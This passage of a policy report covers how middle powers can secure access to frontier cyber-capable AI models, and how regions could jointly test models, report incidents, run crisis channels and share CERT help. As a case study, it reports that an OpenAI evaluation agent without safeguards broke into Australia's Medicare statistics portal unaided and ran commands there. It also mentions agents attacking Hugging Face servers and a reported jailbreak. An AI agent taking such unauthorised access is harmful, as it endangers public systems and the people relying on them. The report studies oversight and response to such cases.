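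### What defenders lose by waiting

Defenders use such a model to find and repair flaws in their own code before attackers find them. By 2 June, the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Many countries without access also benefited, because a repair to a widely used operating system or browser protects anyone who installs the update. These repairs don't protect software that only one country uses, such as a tax system or hospital records database written for a single ministry. Nobody with access has a reason to examine that code, but attackers will be able to once they have a comparable model.

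The head start is short. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months. If that gap still holds, Europe lost between a quarter and nearly half of its time to prepare in the eight weeks between the launch of Mythos Preview and the offer to ENISA.

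That estimate probably overstates the EU's loss. GPT-5.5 had matched the first version of Mythos Preview in the institute's simulated attack, and OpenAI had offered the Commission a cyber version of it in May. The loss was greater for countries that neither company had approached. Finding flaws is also only the first step, and Anthropic reports that the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and repairing those its models find. A ministry with no engineers to write and install fixes would gain little from a list of a thousand flaws in its software, and might be worse off if the list leaked.

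Unequal access also matters between allies. The Next Web reports that US agencies, including the National Security Agency, had been testing Mythos for digital espionage as well as cyber defence. An allied government without the model cannot know which flaws in its systems another government has found and not disclosed.

### The reasons for restricting access

Anthropic's argument starts from the fact that defenders and attackers can use the same search to find flaws. A safe general release needs safeguards that block attackers without blocking legitimate security work. Anthropic wrote in June that it did not have safeguards strong and precise enough for this, and knew of no other developer that did. Until such safeguards exist, each additional user adds an account that someone could steal or misuse. That is a reason to start with a small group whose software the most people depend on, and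 Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. By this standard, an American company whose code runs in every European hospital ranks ahead of a European ministry, and giving the company access first may make Europeans safer.

Washington's reasons are harder to assess because it has not published its evidence. The directive cited national security but gave no details. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak" (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that Amazon researchers had identified. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes a broader concern that Chinese and Russian military and intelligence agencies could misuse advanced models.

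Anthropic objected that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration it saw, this found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It argued that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people on those grounds would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every company. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it also accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

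It can be sensible to act before all the facts are in. Officials who hear of a possible flaw in a powerful model's safeguards cannot tell at first how serious it is, and they can restore access later but cannot undo an attack. The June order was weak because it relied on nationality, which is a poor guide to who is dangerous and which the company could not check. American defenders lost access to the two models along with everyone else.

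The settlement dealt with Washington's concerns. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that Anthropic added classifiers (automatic filters) to block harmful cyber requests and promised the US government access to models before release. Anthropic also agreed to tell the government about malicious activity. None of the reported terms gives allied governments notice of a future suspension or a chance to object.

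Foreign customers are also exposed to American domestic politics. In January the Defense Department cancelled a $200 million contract after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and later labelled the company a "supply chain risk", according to Mint's *We'll begin restoring access tomorrow*. Whether or not the June order was influenced by this dispute, a hospital in Lisbon or Seoul would have no say in another like it.

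### What a group of states can bargain with

A state has leverage if it controls something that the other side wants, cannot easily get elsewhere, and believes the state might withhold. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest inventory of one region's leverage. The research organisation RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published it in December. The paper defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work.

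Europe has a rare asset in chip-making equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips and are needed for nearly all advanced AI chips. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has refused to export these machines to China, which slowed Chinese chipmaking considerably. In a dispute with the United States, Europe could in theory delay deliveries or refuse to maintain the machines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes roughly 90% of the most advanced processors.

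Negele and colleagues present this as an extreme scenario and do not recommend it. ASML relies on an American laser division and a large American workforce, and the US Foreign Direct Product Rule extends American export law to foreign goods made with American technology, so the United States could retaliate against ASML directly. It could also exploit Europe's dependence on American security guarantees, cloud services and energy. Withholding new machines would not affect the chips already running today's models, so it could not have reopened access to Mythos in June. And because export controls remain mainly a national power, the Dutch government would have to make the decision, and bear much of the retaliation, on behalf of all 27 EU members.

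**Market access** is easier to use in a limited way. The EU has about 440 million consumers and is the largest trading partner of the United States. It could require developers that sell there to guarantee access to their best models or supply a certain amount of computing power. It has set similar conditions before, requiring Switzerland to accept free movement of people in return for partial access to the single market. Developers' need for foreign customers should grow as training becomes more expensive. However, a company may withhold a product or delay its launch, leaving European firms with older tools, and the US government may retaliate with trade measures.

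The EU also hopes that companies will apply its rules worldwide to avoid maintaining several versions of a product, which is known as the Brussels effect. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute about whether this works for AI. Christoph (2026) argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere but give full safety documentation only to Europeans, since the paperwork costs little compared with the model. But Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that customising a model for each market is expensive. If Iradukunda is right, European rules could make models safer in Africa and Asia as well. Neither mechanism would oblige a developer to give anyone access.

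The other levers are weaker or belong mainly to countries outside Europe. The figures in this table are from Negele and colleagues.

| Lever | Who holds it | How a group could use it | What it would cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data-centre sites | Countries with land and spare grid capacity, such as the United Arab Emirates; the EU hosts nearly 5% of AI computing power | Grant permits in return for reserved computing time or guaranteed access | Developers can build elsewhere, so the host may have to make concessions too |
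| Energy | Countries with cheap power, such as the Gulf states; EU industrial electricity cost 158% more than American in 2023 | Offer long supply contracts in return for access | Subsidies, or less power for other users |
| Capital | Pension funds, state funds and private investors; EU start-ups received about 6% of AI start-up funding in early 2024 | Buy stakes that carry rights over access, or fund developers at home | Large possible losses; developers with other investors can refuse the terms |
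| Talent | Universities and employers; about 8% of top AI researchers worked in continental Europe in 2022, and 8% in the UK | Recruit researchers with pay, visas and computing power | Salaries and chips; democracies cannot stop researchers from leaving |
| Procurement | Each government, for its own purchases | Buy jointly, and only from suppliers that promise continuity and notice of suspension | Fewer suppliers and perhaps higher prices; a contract cannot override a US export order |

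The United Arab Emirates, for example, plans what it calls the largest AI campus outside the United States and could be allowed to import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. In exchange, it agreed to invest in American data centres of comparable scale and to align its security standards with American ones. These terms tie it more closely to its hardware supplier.

### Is Europe's leverage really so limited?

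Negele and colleagues conclude that dependence on the United States, divisions among European governments and the risk of retaliation leave Europe with limited influence. They finished their research in November 2025, before the Mythos dispute, so the dispute is a fair test of their argument.

The EU waited eight weeks for an offer that covered a single agency. The US government then cut off foreign users of two newer models in one evening, and restored access after negotiating with Anthropic. Negele and colleagues had warned that this could happen even between NATO allies. They cited a Biden administration export framework, since revoked, that would have limited chip sales to 18 EU members and controlled access to the weights of closed models.

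The companies' behaviour is more encouraging for Europe. OpenAI approached the Commission with an offer while its competitor was refusing, as one would expect if companies value access to the European market. Anthropic made an offer after weeks of public pressure and a threat to use the AI Act. That pressure may have worked, but Anthropic was adding about 150 other organisations the same week, so ENISA might have been included anyway. Europe's leverage therefore seems to have some effect on companies and very little on the US government. It is weakest in a case like June's, when the company wants to sell and the government forbids it.

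Negele and colleagues propose an "AGI Preparedness Report", modeled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. The President of the European Commission would ask someone with high political standing and technical credibility to write it. The author would have about six months to answer three questions: how Europe can benefit from AGI while remaining sovereign, how its societies can prepare, and how it can strengthen international stability. Negele and colleagues prefer this to a list of immediate measures because Europe could waste billions on the wrong investments or fail to secure access to systems it turns out to need. Responsibility is also scattered among Commission departments and national capitals, and nobody has settled what Europe would give up in exchange for what.

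The report could date quickly. On METR's fastest estimate, the length of task that AI agents can handle would grow about fourfold in the six months it took to write. A report also creates no new leverage, and the EU could negotiate for notice of suspensions, or qualify more of its agencies for restricted models, without waiting for one. But a plan would be useful in a sudden cut-off, when governments have days to decide which services need a substitute model first and whether to retaliate. This case for planning does not depend on the forecast by Negele and colleagues that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or earlier, because the systems that Europe could not get in 2026 fell well short of AGI.

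### Coalitions and jointly owned models

If one region's leverage is limited, several middle powers might combine theirs. Judging by the supply chain for AI chips, the likely members are the Netherlands for lithography machines, Germany for the optics inside them, Taiwan for manufacturing and South Korea for high-bandwidth memory. Together they control several steps that American developers cannot quickly replace. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military protection, and each member could do better by making a private deal with Washington than by holding out with the others. Stopping supplies would also harm the members' own economies within weeks. The coalition would be more credible if it asked for something modest, such as advance notice of suspensions and a guaranteed place for its members' CERTs (computer emergency response teams) in programmes like Glasswing.

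A second group of proposals would give middle powers a share in the technology itself. The most developed scheme is by Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. It has three international parts:

- An International AI Agency would harmonise national rules for frontier AI and monitor whether countries follow them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material.
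- Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips.
- The United States and its allies would run frontier training together in a public-private partnership. They would start with a pilot, increase investment if it went well, and later absorb the remaining private projects.

Belfield argues that a joint project would be more legitimate, more secure and harder to misuse than one run by a technology company or a single state. States would join for access to chips. Joining would appeal to a middle power because it would become a part-owner instead of just a customer. But the United States, which already controls access, would lead the partnership, and allies would need terms that prevented it from shutting them out as it did in June. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, and acknowledges that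 the scheme makes much less sense if progress stops depending on ever larger concentrations of computing power.

Middle powers may lack the chips and money to build a frontier model without the United States. Belfield estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could use 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4. It would need tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, five gigawatts of power and a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. The EU plans to open up to five "gigafactories" in 2027 or 2028, with about 500,000 advanced chips in total. Even if the EU used them all to train one model, it would have at most a twentieth of the chips in Belfield's estimate, although newer chips are each worth several H100s. The EU's InvestAI programme aims for €200 billion, but Negele and colleagues count only about €7 billion of that as new public funding.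 The Commission and a Franco-German summit each announced a "Frontier AI Initiative" in late 2025, but neither had published details by that November.

Schwab and colleagues report Anton Leicht's view that the urge to build sovereign AI is a mistake that could leave these countries on a "permanent periphery", spending heavily on models that remain second-best. The cost figures make this hard to dispute for a model meant to match the leading ones.

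A cheaper option is to pool computing power for running models and leave frontier training to others. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by months, but no government can switch off a copy that a region already holds. Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model to investigate the July attack on its servers. A group of states could keep such models on shared machines, test them for security problems and adapt them to its own languages and software. Its models would be somewhat behind the best, but the service would continue during a dispute. The group would still depend on imported chips and on foreign developers continuing to publish their weights. Attackers can download the same models, so this option would keep defenders working but would not put them ahead.

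### What middle powers have actually adopted

Proposals for coalitions assume that members could agree on what to ask of developers. Schwab and colleagues' survey of twenty jurisdictions, with data to July 2026, suggests that they are not ready to agree. The survey covers rules meant to reduce risk but not investment in computing power, which many of these governments consider more urgent.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas studied: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only the EU and South Korea have legal duties in force, across the whole economy, that require providers of general-purpose AI to assess its risks. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile had drafted bills with mandatory provisions, but none had passed. Canada relies on a voluntary code. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that the code has little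 influence because most large frontier developers have not signed it.

The details of existing rules would make a joint demand difficult. Fifteen of the jurisdictions use a verbal description to define which models a rule covers, and only two use a numerical threshold or a formal designation. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, 90 allow or require self-assessment and 30 allow an independent tester. Most of the provisions name a kind of test without defining a passing result. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to send the results to a named authority, so a government that wanted to warn its neighbours about a model might never receive the information.

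These governments have been building the capacity to examine AI systems themselves. Twenty-three provisions set up safety institutes, test environments or similar bodies without imposing a duty on any company. These bodies need a developer's cooperation to examine a closed model, but they can test open-weight models immediately, and none of these governments needs US permission to share the findings.

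## How could states in a region test systems, warn each other and respond together?

A finding about a dangerous model protects a neighbouring state only if it reaches somebody who can act on it in time. Joint tests of models, notification of incidents, crisis channels between officials, and mutual assistance between emergency teams can help. Governments already use versions of these four procedures against ordinary cyber attacks. They are harder to run for advanced AI, mainly because a developer in another country often holds the best evidence of what a model can do or has done.

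### Joint evaluation

In a joint evaluation, several AI safety institutes run the same tests on the same model and compare the results. For a closed model they first need an access agreement with the developer, which has to settle several points:

- Which versions may the institutes test, and how long before release?
- Will the developer switch off the safeguards, so that testers can see what the model could do for an attacker?
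- Which records may the testers keep?
- Which governments may see the results, and how much may they publish?

A region's institutes would do best to negotiate one agreement together, since a developer could offer a small country less than a large one. Even together, they would bargain from a weak position. WUSF's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, describes a lopsided balance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess. In late September, six American technology companies pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The pledge is voluntary and does not oblige an auditor to warn other governments, such as those of Kenya or Indonesia.

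The institutes then agree on the tests. They can publish some questions so that others can repeat the work, but they have to keep the rest secret, because a model trained on the answers will get a misleading score. They also have to agree on settings, such as how many tokens an agent can use. An agent allowed 100 million tokens will usually get further into a simulated network than one allowed 10 million, so two institutes with different limits could report different levels of danger for the same model.

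Regional testers can check things that a developer in California has little reason to examine, such as whether safeguards that work in English fail in another language. Local engineers can also build a copy of a national hospital database, without real patient data, and let an AI agent attack it. One state could build a copy of a payment system and another a copy of a power company's control room, and every state in the region could use both.

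The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has the most experience of joint testing. It is global, but a region could copy its methods. Governments founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name and mandate at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 (CADE, *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*). The United Kingdom coordinates it (Digital Watch, *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*). UK AISI (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

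The network ran its first joint test in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. The testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi, Malay and Telugu, and found that safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others. They also used AI models to grade answers, but these did not always agree with human reviewers, so a region that automates its grading will still need native speakers to check it.

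The third test, published in July 2025, assessed AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australia's Department of Industry, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). Members divided the work, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). In July 2026 the network published its first best-practice document.

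So far this work has improved testing methods more than it has controlled products. UK AISI says the third test aimed to advance the science of agent evaluation and build common best practice, which falls short of deciding whether a model is safe to release. The United States, the member with the most leading developers, is also missing from the published lists of participants in the second and third tests.

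Sharing the work can make the results more precise. The UK institute found that Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 60% for its true success rate. If five institutes each ran ten attempts with the same settings and the model succeeded in 15 of the 50, the interval would narrow to between 19% and 44%. All 50 attempts would cost about $4,250 at $85 each, the institute's figure for Claude Opus 4.6. For a test of this size, access and skilled staff are much scarcer than computing power.

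Tests predict real behaviour poorly, and cooperation between states does not solve that problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about how a model will behave outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as testers move from single models to groups of agents. A developer may also improve a model after the test, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If a model breaks into a copy of a hospital network during a test, the ministry should repair the real network, but it can learn little from a failed attempt about what next month's version could do.

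### Incident notification

Incident notification is a duty or promise to tell others, within a set time, that an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm. States could adopt the deadlines in the EU's NIS2 directive, a 2022 cybersecurity law. It requires operators in sectors such as energy, health and public administration to send three messages after a significant incident.

| Deadline | Message | Content |
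| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 hours after becoming aware | Early warning | Whether the operator suspects a malicious act, and whether other countries may be affected |
| 72 hours after becoming aware | Notification | A first assessment of severity and impact, with any technical traces that others can search for |
| One month after the notification | Final report | The probable cause, the countermeasures and any effects across borders |

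The stages help because an organisation knows little in the first hours and wants to be certain before it writes to a government. The early warning requires only a suspicion. The CERT or other authority that receives it should reply within a day if it can, and must tell any other member states affected by the incident.

NIS2 requires the organisation that suffers an incident to report it. This works badly for incidents involving AI agents, because the victim may not notice them. An AI version would have to require the developer to report as well, as the EU's AI Act does for serious incidents involving the most capable models.

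States would also need to agree on what counts as an incident. The test in NIS2 is whether an event has caused or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. Experts disagree about the right trigger for AI. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo expects the United States and China to notify each other when an agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce many more reports, but Chan's would leave out near misses that others could learn from.

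A region could use both triggers if it sorted incidents by severity. The scale below is illustrative.

| Level | Example | Who hears, and when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. An agent tries to get in and fails | An agent probes a foreign ministry's website | National authorities, in a quarterly summary |
| 2. An agent gets in but does no lasting damage | The breach of Australia's Medicare portal | The affected state's CERT, within 72 hours |
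| 3. An agent causes damage or attacks on a large scale | The attack on 41 Hugging Face servers | All CERTs in the region, within 24 hours |
| 4. Operators cannot stop the agent, or it reaches military or nuclear systems | No publicly known case | Crisis contacts immediately, then political leaders |

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach the leaders of both countries. Reports of less serious incidents, such as a failed login, could go directly to technical staff, so that they don't have to wait for a minister to read them first.

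A report can reveal where a network is weak, possibly to a neighbour's intelligence service. CERTs already limit this risk with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how widely a recipient may share a message, from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone). The early warning can also omit how the agent got in. The sender can give those details only to the organisation that has to repair the flaw, then describe the flaw to the rest of the region once it is fixed. A government that expects its neighbours to exploit even this limited information will still withhold warnings, so this kind of sharing suits the EU better than the ASEAN Regional Forum.

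Companies may also stay silent because a report can bring lawsuits and bad publicity. Under NIS2, notifying must not increase an organisation's liability. American aviation rules go further and usually spare pilots a penalty if they report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system within ten days. A similar rule would suit near misses involving AI, but a company should still be liable for damage it causes and for incidents it hides. If victims and developers both have to report, an authority can compare their reports and ask about any gaps.

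### The Medicare portal breach

Australia's experience in 2026 shows how much a deadline could help. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events that followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament.

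The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It got the server to run instructions sent through the public interface without a password. It read program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

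The table gives dates in Australian Eastern Standard Time and compares what happened with a rule requiring OpenAI to notify the affected agency within 72 hours of becoming aware.

| Date | What happened | With a 72-hour duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June, 4 to 5 a.m. (18 June in the United States) | The agent gets into the portal | No change, because nobody is aware of the breach |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | The clock starts |
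| 15 August | Australia still knows nothing | Notification is due |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public | OpenAI is 26 days late |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Services Australia finds the email in a daily check | |
| 15 September | Its security team confirms the flaw | A final report is due |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber coordinator know by now | |
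| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public | |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August and puts the total delay at 84 days, from 18 June to 10 September. That count uses the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email. In a single time zone, the delay was 83 days. OpenAI took 54 days to record the breach and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia.

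A duty to report within 72 hours would have cut OpenAI's delay from 29 days to three. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Under a deadline like the one in NIS2, it would have had to send an early warning by 13 August and continue its investigation afterwards. Services Australia could then have closed the security hole almost four weeks sooner. This would have helped even though the agent had already left, because any other attacker could have used the same hole in the meantime.

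The duty would not have affected the first 54 days. Australia would still have learned of the breach 57 days after it happened, because OpenAI found it only in a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the Australian government had not noticed the breach either, and that Albanese said the investigation would examine why.

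A reporting deadline that starts only when a company becomes aware of a breach also gives it little reason to look for one. Governments could add a deadline for reviewing runs. If OpenAI had been required to review every run with internet access within seven days, and had found the breach on the seventh, Australia would have heard by 29 June, ten days after the event. To check that many runs, the company would need automated monitors and staff who act on the alerts. OpenAI's staff did not act on them before the Hugging Face attack.

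Whether a company must report a breach also depends on what triggers the reporting rule. An agent read aggregate statistics and file names on an old portal, but caused no severe disruption or obvious financial loss. OpenAI might not have had to report the breach under a rule based only on serious harm.

A duty on OpenAI would not have fixed the handling in Canberra either. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, and another week passed before it reached the Prime Minister's office. If OpenAI had met the deadline of 15 August, its message would have arrived on a Saturday. A developer needs the address of someone who is on duty at weekends and knows whom to call next.

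### Crisis channels

While notification provides details by a deadline, a crisis channel lets an official ask a foreign counterpart within minutes, "Is this yours, and can you stop it?" Such a call might have shortened the nine days OpenAI took to connect the Hugging Face attack with its own agents.

States can set up a simple channel with a list of contacts. Each state names an office that answers day and night, rather than an individual, who may go on holiday or change jobs. The person on duty needs technical knowledge, or immediate access to somebody who has it, and permission to answer simple questions without waiting for a minister. The first message can be a short statement of what the sender has seen, whether it is continuing, and whether the sender is giving a warning or asking for help.

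The recipient of a message has to know that it is genuine. In November 2008, two days after the terrorist attacks in Mumbai began, a caller claiming to be India's foreign minister phoned Pakistan's president and threatened him, and Pakistan put its air force on alert. India denied that its minister had made the call. Voice cloning now makes this kind of hoax much easier. To verify a message, an official can call back on a number agreed in advance or check a digital signature. States should also have a second channel on a separate network, in case an attacker has compromised the first.

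Drills let states find wrong contact details and unstaffed posts before an emergency. Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963, sent each other test messages every hour. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which includes both Russia and the United States, sends occasional test messages to its members' cyber contacts. An AI exercise could give two states different halves of the information about an incident and measure how long they take to combine it.

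The United States and China are setting up the most prominent AI channel. In their first attempt, at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The two countries still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. They returned to the idea of an emergency channel in May 2026, after the debut of Claude Mythos Preview alarmed both governments.

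On 25 September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. China confirmed the agreement the next day but used the word AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments also created a separate dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

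Little is known about how the channel has operated since. The White House set no starting date and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, as the Greek outlet InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the two countries as establishing it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

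Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Washington the next day, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent added that the leaders had agreed that AI should never take major military actions on its own, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement. None of these reports mentions a drill or an actual message on the incident channel.

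Triolo told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents at home, because it cannot share incidents it does not know about. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and probably assign technical staff. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but only if both sides trust that sensitive information will be protected.

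Earlier military contacts give reason for caution. China and the United States have had an agreement on maritime safety talks since 1998, but the meetings stopped in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and did not resume until April 2024, leaving a 20-month gap when tension was high (UA.News, *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*). Contacts have since recovered, and the two militaries' working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to the Chinese state outlet Global Times (*China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for a habit of talking before an emergency. Routine technical messages would help to build that habit, and governments might find them easier to continue during a dispute than formal meetings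 between admirals.

Triolo's proposed trigger for the channel covers only access to systems in the United States or China, so it would not have applied to the breach in Australia. A group of states could ask Washington and Beijing to pass on any warning that concerns its members.

### Mutual assistance through CERTs

A warning is of little use to a state that lacks the people to respond. CERTs already help one another informally, and a regional agreement could extend this to AI agents. A response might run as follows:

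1. The CERT in the affected state asks the developer to preserve the agent's records, including its instructions, its commands and its written reasoning. These may explain within hours what the victim's own logs would never show.
2. It sends neighbouring CERTs the technical traces, such as the internet addresses, account names and files that the agent used.
3. The neighbours search their own logs and report any matches, which shows how far the agent went.
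4. If the affected state needs more help, it requests specialists from a shared reserve, who work remotely or travel.
5. The teams write a joint account and send it to the region once the affected organisations have repaired the flaws.

The reserve should also have an open-weight model running on its own machines before an incident, in case commercial models refuse the work, as they did for Hugging Face.

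Sharing specialists can save a great deal of money. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten states has a 10% chance of needing an outside team for any given month, and that incidents are independent. Three shared teams would be enough in almost 99% of months. Without sharing, each state would have to employ its own team, which would sit idle nine months in ten.

The calculation no longer holds if the incidents are connected. An AI model that finds a flaw in widely used software can attack all ten states in the same week, and three teams would have to choose between ten governments. States would probably keep their own experts at home in case they were attacked next. The agreement should therefore set out in advance who gets help first, perhaps hospitals and power before ministries' websites, and the region should have arrangements with partners outside it.

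Nuclear safety offers a legal model for warning and assistance. States adopted two conventions within five months of the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, one on early notification and one on assistance. Under the assistance convention, governments tell the International Atomic Energy Agency which experts and equipment they could lend. The state that asks for help normally directs the work on its own territory, and the convention settles costs and legal immunity in advance. A cyber version would also need rules on data, because a visiting team may see inside a ministry's network. Some governments will accept only remote advice, or only a team from outside the region.

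Small states may be unable to use the information they receive. Even Australia, which has a 24-hour security centre, needed five days and help from specialist testers to confirm the flaw OpenAI had described.

A regional desk can do part of the work for a small state by turning a long technical report into short instructions, such as which product to update and which addresses to block, in a language the recipient uses. It can then phone to check that someone has acted, and send a team if nobody there is able to. ASEAN's regional CERT could take on this role in Southeast Asia. If a ministry depends on a foreign contractor, the contact list has to include the contractor too, because the ministry may have no staff who can install the update.

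## What limits could a region agree on, and how could they be checked?

Incident notification and mutual assistance help only after something has gone wrong. States can also agree beforehand not to do certain things with AI, or to do them only under set conditions. A state gains little from such a limit unless it can tell whether its neighbours are keeping to it, so the method of checking matters as much as the wording. Several regions have faced this problem with nuclear material and with armies, with mixed results.

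### Three kinds of limit

States could limit what their armed forces may leave to software. They could require a person to approve every attack (a human "in the loop"), or only require a person to watch the system and be able to stop it (a human "on the loop"). The second rule is much weaker, because an officer supervising forty drones may have only a few seconds to object to any one of them. For nuclear weapons, the usual proposal is to bar AI systems from deciding to launch. The United States and China made a similar promise in November 2024. Even a strict version would allow AI systems to sort radar and satellite data for the people who decide, and a false alarm at that stage could still lead to a launch.

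A limit on deployment restricts the release or use of a system that can do something dangerous, such as take over a company's network unaided. Belfield describes a strict version, the release gate, in which independent testers examine the model. If their results do not show that it is acceptably safe, the regulator can demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before release. States without a frontier developer can apply such a limit only within their own territory, by restricting which systems their ministries, banks and hospitals run and which ones cloud companies host there.

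A limit on training applies earlier, which matters because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, when thieves could already steal it. Belfield therefore defends using computing power as a rough proxy for danger, since a government can know the size of a training run before it starts. At first, a developer planning a run above a set threshold would only have to notify its government. Later it might have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval, as companies do before a rocket launch. The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

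Each of these limits has gaps. A training threshold misses a small model trained well for one dangerous task. A deployment limit fails if someone steals the model first. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a company could probably stop theft by criminal gangs or disloyal employees. Military limits often cover decisions that no outsider can observe.

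### Where the regions agree and differ on military AI

Governments have discussed military limits at length. In 2025 Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands convened five regional consultations on military AI, run by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), ahead of a February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain. Yasmin Afina attended all five and summarises them in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*.

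| Consultation | Place and month | Concerns that stood out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asia-Pacific | Seoul, May | Scarce funding, and too few voices from the Pacific islands |
| Europe and North America | Geneva, June | Pressure to develop military AI quickly because of the war in Ukraine |
| West Asia and the Middle East | Islamabad, June | AI in a nuclear crisis, and human control at every stage |
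| Africa | Nairobi, August | AI in the hands of armed groups |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | New York, December | Preventing risks, and avoiding any text that might legitimise nuclear weapons |

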